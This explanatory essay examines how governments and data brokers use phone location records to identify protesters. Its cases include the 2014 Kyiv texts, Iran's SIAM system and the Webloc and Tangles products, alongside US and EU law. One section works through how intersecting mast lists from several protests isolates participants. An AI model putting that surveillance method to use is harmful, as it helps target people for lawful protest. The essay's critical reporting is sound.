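Shortly after midnight on 21 January 2014, people near clashes between police and protesters in Kyiv received a text message that read, "Dear subscriber, you are registered as a participant in a mass disturbance." A law restricting demonstrations took effect the same day. PBS's *Ukrainian government sends warning to protesters via text message* (2014) attributes the message to the government and adds that it did not appear to stop the riots. President Viktor Yanukovych fled the city a month later.

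Who sent the message is less certain than that report suggests. The Independent noted that the message appeared to come only from "111". According to Bitdefender's *Dear subscriber, you are registered as a participant in a mass disturbance*, all three Ukrainian mobile operators denied sending it and said nobody had asked them for their customers' locations. They suggested that hackers might have used fake masts. But a Kyiv court ruling made public at about the same time had ordered one of them, Kyivstar, to disclose information.

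The sender did not need to know anything about the recipients, because a mobile operator can text every phone connected to a mast, and so can someone with a fake mast. The word "registered" implied that the authorities had a file of names. There may have been no such file, but the recipients could not check.

### What a list of phones near a protest can prove

If someone did keep a list in Kyiv, it would have shown which phones connected to which masts that night. To treat the owners as participants, the police would have had to assume that each phone was in the street rather than in a flat above it, that its registered owner was carrying it, and that the owner had come to protest. The Independent pointed out that the recipients may simply have been nearby. Such a list is better evidence on narrower questions. For example, it could help to refute someone's claim to have spent the night across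 town.

In the earlier example of a city-centre mast, only about 7 per cent of the 5,400 phones on the list belonged to protesters. The police can pick out protesters much more accurately by comparing lists from several protests. Suppose the operator has 400,000 customers in the city, half the protesters also attend a second protest across town, and the second list is as long as the first. About 200 protesters would be on both lists. Of the 5,000 bystanders on the first list, only about 62 would be on the second by chance, so protesters would make up 76 per cent of the phones on both. If half of those 200 protesters went to a third protest, about 100 protesters and perhaps one bystander would be on all three lists.

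Some people who aren't protesters would pass every comparison. If 20 reporters and police officers used the same operator and worked at all three protests, their phones would make up about one in six of those remaining. The method also can't find the eight people above the bakery unless they go to protests, because the police don't know which places and times to compare.

### Iran's SIAM system

In 2022 someone who claimed to have hacked Ariantel, an Iranian mobile operator, gave its internal files to reporters. The Intercept's *Hacked Documents* (2022) describes two manuals from those files. They cover SIAM, a web program that gives Iran's telecoms regulator direct access to customers' records and connections. One of SIAM's roughly 40 functions lists the phones that have connected to a chosen mast. Another produces a customer's call records, with the time, place and recipient of each call.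 Officials can also look up a customer's address, employer and father's name. They can therefore list the phones that connected to a mast near a protest, then find out where each owner lives and whom they called.

SIAM can also restrict people's communications by cutting a phone off from the internet or forcing it onto an old 2G network, which is slow and makes calls easier to intercept. Amir Rashidi, an expert on digital rights in Iran, told The Intercept that this had happened to people's phones during the protests that began in September 2022, mostly in the late afternoon and evening. Some of the people affected only lived near the demonstrations. A government willing to disrupt a whole neighbourhood's phones doesn't need to find out who is protesting, as the repression view would predict.

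The manuals do not mention protesters, so they show what SIAM could do rather than how officials used it. The best evidence that Iran tracked phones at protests comes from people the authorities contacted. The Intercept saw undated text messages in which police in the city of Isfahan told recipients that they had been in a place of "unrest" and warned them not to return. Many other Iranians reported receiving similar messages in the weeks before the article appeared. Some demonstrators said that agents who came to their homes knew where they had been and when they had filmed with their phones.

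Location records are the simplest explanation for the texts, because they give the police a phone number straight away. The police could also have identified people from cameras or informants and then looked up their numbers, but that would be slow for so many people. Emails show that the regulator and Ariantel were still discussing SIAM in August 2022, a month before the protests. TechRadar's *Be aware, someone is watching*, a later article on the leaked documents, says the evidence cannot confirm that all the functions were in place. But Gary Miller, a mobile security researcher at Citizen Lab, told TechRadar that Iran's authorities "don't require something unless they use it".

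### Webloc and its customers

Iran's regulator can order operators to open their systems. A police force without that power, or one interested in people abroad, can buy location data from the advertising industry instead. Webloc is one product that provides this data. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies introduced it in 2020, and the American company Penlink has sold it since the two companies merged in 2023.

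According to a 2021 sales document that Citizen Lab obtained, Webloc provided records from 500 million phones and other devices around the world, updated every four to 24 hours. Customers could access records going back up to three years, according to a 2023 document related to a contract with a US police agency. These figures come from sellers and are several years old, and Citizen Lab could not assess how much Webloc covers now. If the 500 million devices were spread evenly across the world's population, about one person in 16 would have one, so a group of eight would on average have less than one device in the data.

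Customers can search by place, drawing a boundary on a map to list the devices inside it, or by the identifier of a device they already know. They can also search for devices that were in two or more places. Police in Goliad County, Texas, used that function after finding a shop receipt while investigating a driver they suspected of carrying undocumented immigrants. An analyst found six phones that had been at both the shop and an immigration checkpoint. The sheriff did not say whether this led to an arrest. Police in Tucson, Arizona, looked for phones that had been near a series of thefts and burglaries, and found a flat that the same phones returned to after each crime.

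Location data from apps contain many errors, but Citizen Lab argues that they are good enough to follow a known device. Suppose a data broker has an accurate record of each of the eight people at only one Thursday meeting in ten, and its other records are missing or wrong. If an agency already knew one member's phone, three years of data would contain about 16 accurate records of it at the flat, which would probably be enough to find the address. An agency looking for an unknown group would need records of phones in the same place at the same time. The broker would accurately record any given pair of the eight at the same meeting only about once in 100 weeks, and many pairs of strangers in a city are near each other that often by chance.

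Hungary's domestic intelligence agency has used Webloc since at least 2022, according to Citizen Lab and the investigative outlet VSquare. In March 2026 the Hungarian government bought six more licences. The number of licences limits how many analysts can use the software at once, but not how many people they can track. El Salvador's national police bought Webloc and two related products in December 2020 and used them for about a year. American customers have included Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Navy's intelligence agency, the Texas state police and local forces in Los Angeles, Dallas and Durham.

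Citizen Lab reports no case in which Hungary or El Salvador used Webloc against an opponent, but critics of both governments have reason to worry. Hungary used Pegasus, a program that takes control of a phone, against journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians. VSquare's sources feared that Hungary might use Cobwebs products in the same way, since its intelligence agencies don't need a judge's approval to collect data. In El Salvador, Citizen Lab found Pegasus on the phones of at least 22 staff members of the news outlet El Faro.

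### Files and statistics on protesters

Penlink sells Webloc as an add-on to Tangles, a program for searching social media and the rest of the web. An analyst can enter a name, email address or phone number to find a person's accounts, then examine their posts, contacts and attendance at events. Tangles relies mainly on what people have made public, so it depends less on behavioural traces than Webloc does.

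The US Department of Homeland Security used Tangles in 2020 to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland, Oregon, according to an internal report that Senator Ron Wyden published. A leaked Cobwebs training manual from that year used Black Lives Matter groups, protesters and a journalist as examples of people to monitor. Another manual, from 2022, explained how to target people who had protested on 6 January 2021. Customers can evidently use the software to investigate whichever protesters they want, but in each of these cases someone had already chosen the targets.

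Tucson's police bought Cobwebs software for sex trafficking investigations, with money from a border security fund. They also used it to monitor protests when presidential and vice-presidential candidates visited the city. Citizen Lab does not say whether officers used location data or public posts to do this.

Meta, which owns Facebook, banned Cobwebs in 2021. Meta reported that Cobwebs' customers frequently targeted activists, opposition politicians and officials in Hong Kong and Mexico, and that some used fake accounts to trick people into revealing information. Cobwebs called the report false. If Meta was right, these customers were targeting people whose political roles were already public.

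Penlink says Citizen Lab has misunderstood its business and described products that no longer exist. In an April 2026 email to Citizen Lab, Penlink (2026) wrote that it complies with US state privacy laws, lets Americans opt out of the sale of their data, and has registered as a data broker in several jurisdictions. It also told Citizen Lab that Webloc now contains only locations tied to device identifiers, without details such as age, gender or interests. Citizen Lab could not verify this, and notes that a Penlink document apparently created in 2025 says Webloc "generates demographic insights".

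Penlink gave a fuller reply in July, in a statement to the Committee to Protect Journalists (Penlink, 2026). It said that its licence forbids customers to abuse human rights, and that it refuses to work with countries that have a history of disregarding civil liberties. It also said that its products do not let customers target people by affiliation, occupation or attendance at sensitive places such as schools and hospitals. It added that its suppliers obtain users' consent and remove sensitive locations from the data.

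Removing hospitals and schools from the data would protect some people, but protests usually take place in streets and squares, and nothing in the statement suggests that suppliers remove those places. A customer who draws a boundary around a square during a march selects people by what they were doing there, even if the software has no field for political affiliation. The licence terms might deter some misuse, but outsiders cannot tell how Penlink enforces them.

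The data broker Mobilewalla apparently did something similar, without a police customer, for its report on the George Floyd protests, described earlier. A private company with no legal powers could therefore study a protest within weeks. It still needed to know where the protest was, and its published totals do not show how accurately it classified people.

### Buying records instead of getting a warrant

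The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, which usually means police need a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's phone mast records from an operator. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that a later case, *Chatrie v. United States*, concerned whether the ruling also applies to a few hours of location data from a technology company.

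In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were near a crime scene around the time of the crime. Google's records led them to Okello Chatrie. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining those records was a search. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's opinion that people do not share private information with the government "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data.

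The court did not ban geofence warrants. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, it left lower courts to decide whether this warrant was specific enough and had sufficient grounds. Their answer will matter to protesters because a warrant for a square during a march would cover everyone there, including many who had broken no law.

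The ruling also leaves room for agencies to buy the same kind of records. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes a passage in which the court describes police intruding on privacy when they "demand" location data. An agency that pays a willing broker can argue that it has demanded nothing. The opposite argument is that people who let a weather app read their location have no more agreed to inform the police than people who use Google's maps. Kagan's reasoning seems to favour that argument, but *Chatrie* did not involve purchased data.

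An internal Department of Homeland Security report released in 2023 found that ICE and other parts of the department had broken federal law in how they bought and used phone location data. ICE said it had stopped using such data late that year. It then bought licences for Tangles and Webloc worth up to $2.3 million, running from September 2025 to September 2026. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress called for an investigation into agencies' purchases of Americans' location data.

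The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have forbidden such purchases, in the previous Congress, but it did not become law, according to a letter published by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus. Wyden's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* would bar federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*, by the government watchdog POGO, says a rival bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee also addresses the problem.

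Both bills depend on a wider dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, including their messages with Americans. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. The government wants Congress to restore the law, while reformers want to require a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans' messages. The House rejected such a requirement in 2024 in a 212 to 212 tie.

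In late 2026 supporters of Section 702 were considering adding its renewal to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, notes that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the law if renewal waited for the new Congress. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, says that the matter was unsettled as of 18 November. Reformers see the renewal as their best chance to restrict agencies' purchases of data as well, and renewing the law unchanged would leave agencies free to continue buying it.

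Because the law permits so much, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about the wording of a contract. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its AI for "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic refused, partly because agencies can lawfully buy so much data about Americans. In March Hegseth declared the company's AI a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered it removed from military systems.

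On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld that decision by two votes to one. The judges ruled on the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier, not on whether mass surveillance with purchased data would be constitutional. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree. The dispute concerned what the Pentagon might do with the software, and is not evidence that the Pentagon was searching for domestic opponents.

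### What EU law forbids and what it exempts

European law puts more limits on the companies that collect and sell the data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), location records tied to an advertising identifier are personal data, and a company may not reuse them for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Citizen Lab concludes that an app maker could hardly ever lawfully share location data collected for advertising if the data will be used for government surveillance. The GDPR also gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions. Separate rules allow the police to use such data only where strictly necessary.

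The EU's AI Act, whose bans took effect in February 2025, forbids some practices that might be used to search for dissidents. Nobody may use AI to infer a person's political opinions from biometric data such as a face. The police may not use AI to predict that somebody will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. They may use live face recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack.

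These bans do not fully cover behavioural traces. Purchases and phone locations are not normally biometric data, so the ban on inferring political opinions from biometrics does not seem to cover them. A system that predicted who would attend a lawful demonstration would not be predicting a crime. The GDPR and the police rules would still restrict how the data is used, but they do not ban this kind of system outright.

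The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and the GDPR does not cover a state's own national security work. Hungary's use of Webloc may well fall under both exemptions because the user is an intelligence agency, but the companies that supplied the data are not exempt. In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state cannot require phone operators to hand all their customers' traffic and location data to its intelligence agencies, even for national security. That ruling would forbid the most direct way for an EU government to get the records it needed to search its whole population, but a government that buys similar data from a broker does not have to give operators such an order.

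### The cases sorted by task

An agency can watch a known place, follow a known person, or search a whole population for opponents it has never heard of. According to the capability view, AI will make the last of these possible. Seven of the cases above are detailed enough to show what the search started from.

| Case | What the search started from | Task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv text messages | Streets with clashes | Known place | Recipients' phones; sender unconfirmed |
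| Isfahan text messages | Sites of "unrest" | Known place | Messages that The Intercept saw |
| Mobilewalla's protest report | Marches | Known place | Published totals and FTC allegations |
| Tucson thefts and burglaries | Crime scenes | Known place | Internal police report |
| Goliad County phones | A shop and a checkpoint | Known place | Interviews with the sheriff |
| Portland dossiers | Protesters | Known person | Internal government report |
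| Cobwebs customers in Hong Kong and Mexico | Activists, politicians and officials | Known person | Meta's report, which Cobwebs denied |

Five of these cases involved a known place and two involved known people. None was a search of a whole population for unknown opponents. SIAM could support a search by place or by person, but none of the functions The Intercept describes would pick out opponents from the whole population.

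In the United States, Connecticut's judicial marshals, who protect the state's courts, bought Cobwebs software to monitor "potential civil unrest" and "subversive groups" in connection with threats against judges and staff. They may have wanted to discover groups they had not yet identified, but the procurement notice shows only what the marshals hoped the software would do. The software probably searched public posts, so it would have missed a group that posted nothing.

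The wider record adds few cases of governments detecting dissent from population-scale behavioural data. In Xinjiang, officials searched data on a whole population using rules they had written themselves. The US National Security Agency used SKYNET to look for al-Qaeda's couriers rather than political opponents, and CO-TRAVELER mainly to find associates of known targets. Geedge has exported censorship software, but its predictive systems were still under development in 2024.

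These cases probably understate what states do, because some kinds of surveillance are much easier to discover than others. Thousands of people find out when the police text everyone near a protest, but someone whom an agency picked out from the whole population might be questioned about something else and never learn why. Citizen Lab sent 96 requests for information to European police forces and other public bodies, and none of the recipients confirmed using Webloc. In Britain, 39 of the 44 police forces it asked would neither confirm nor deny having it. The Texas Observer contacted 80 public defenders' offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers, and none could point to a court record that mentioned Tangles. An American Civil Liberties Union lawyer concluded that the software was either a huge waste of money or something the police were hiding from the courts.

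Records of how police use these products are consistent with individual investigations. Detectives in the Los Angeles police's robbery, homicide and major crimes divisions queried their Cobwebs system 136 times in 2022 and 1,319 times in 2023. Continuous screening of the city's four million residents would leave a different kind of record, though an intelligence agency that did this would be unlikely to publish it.
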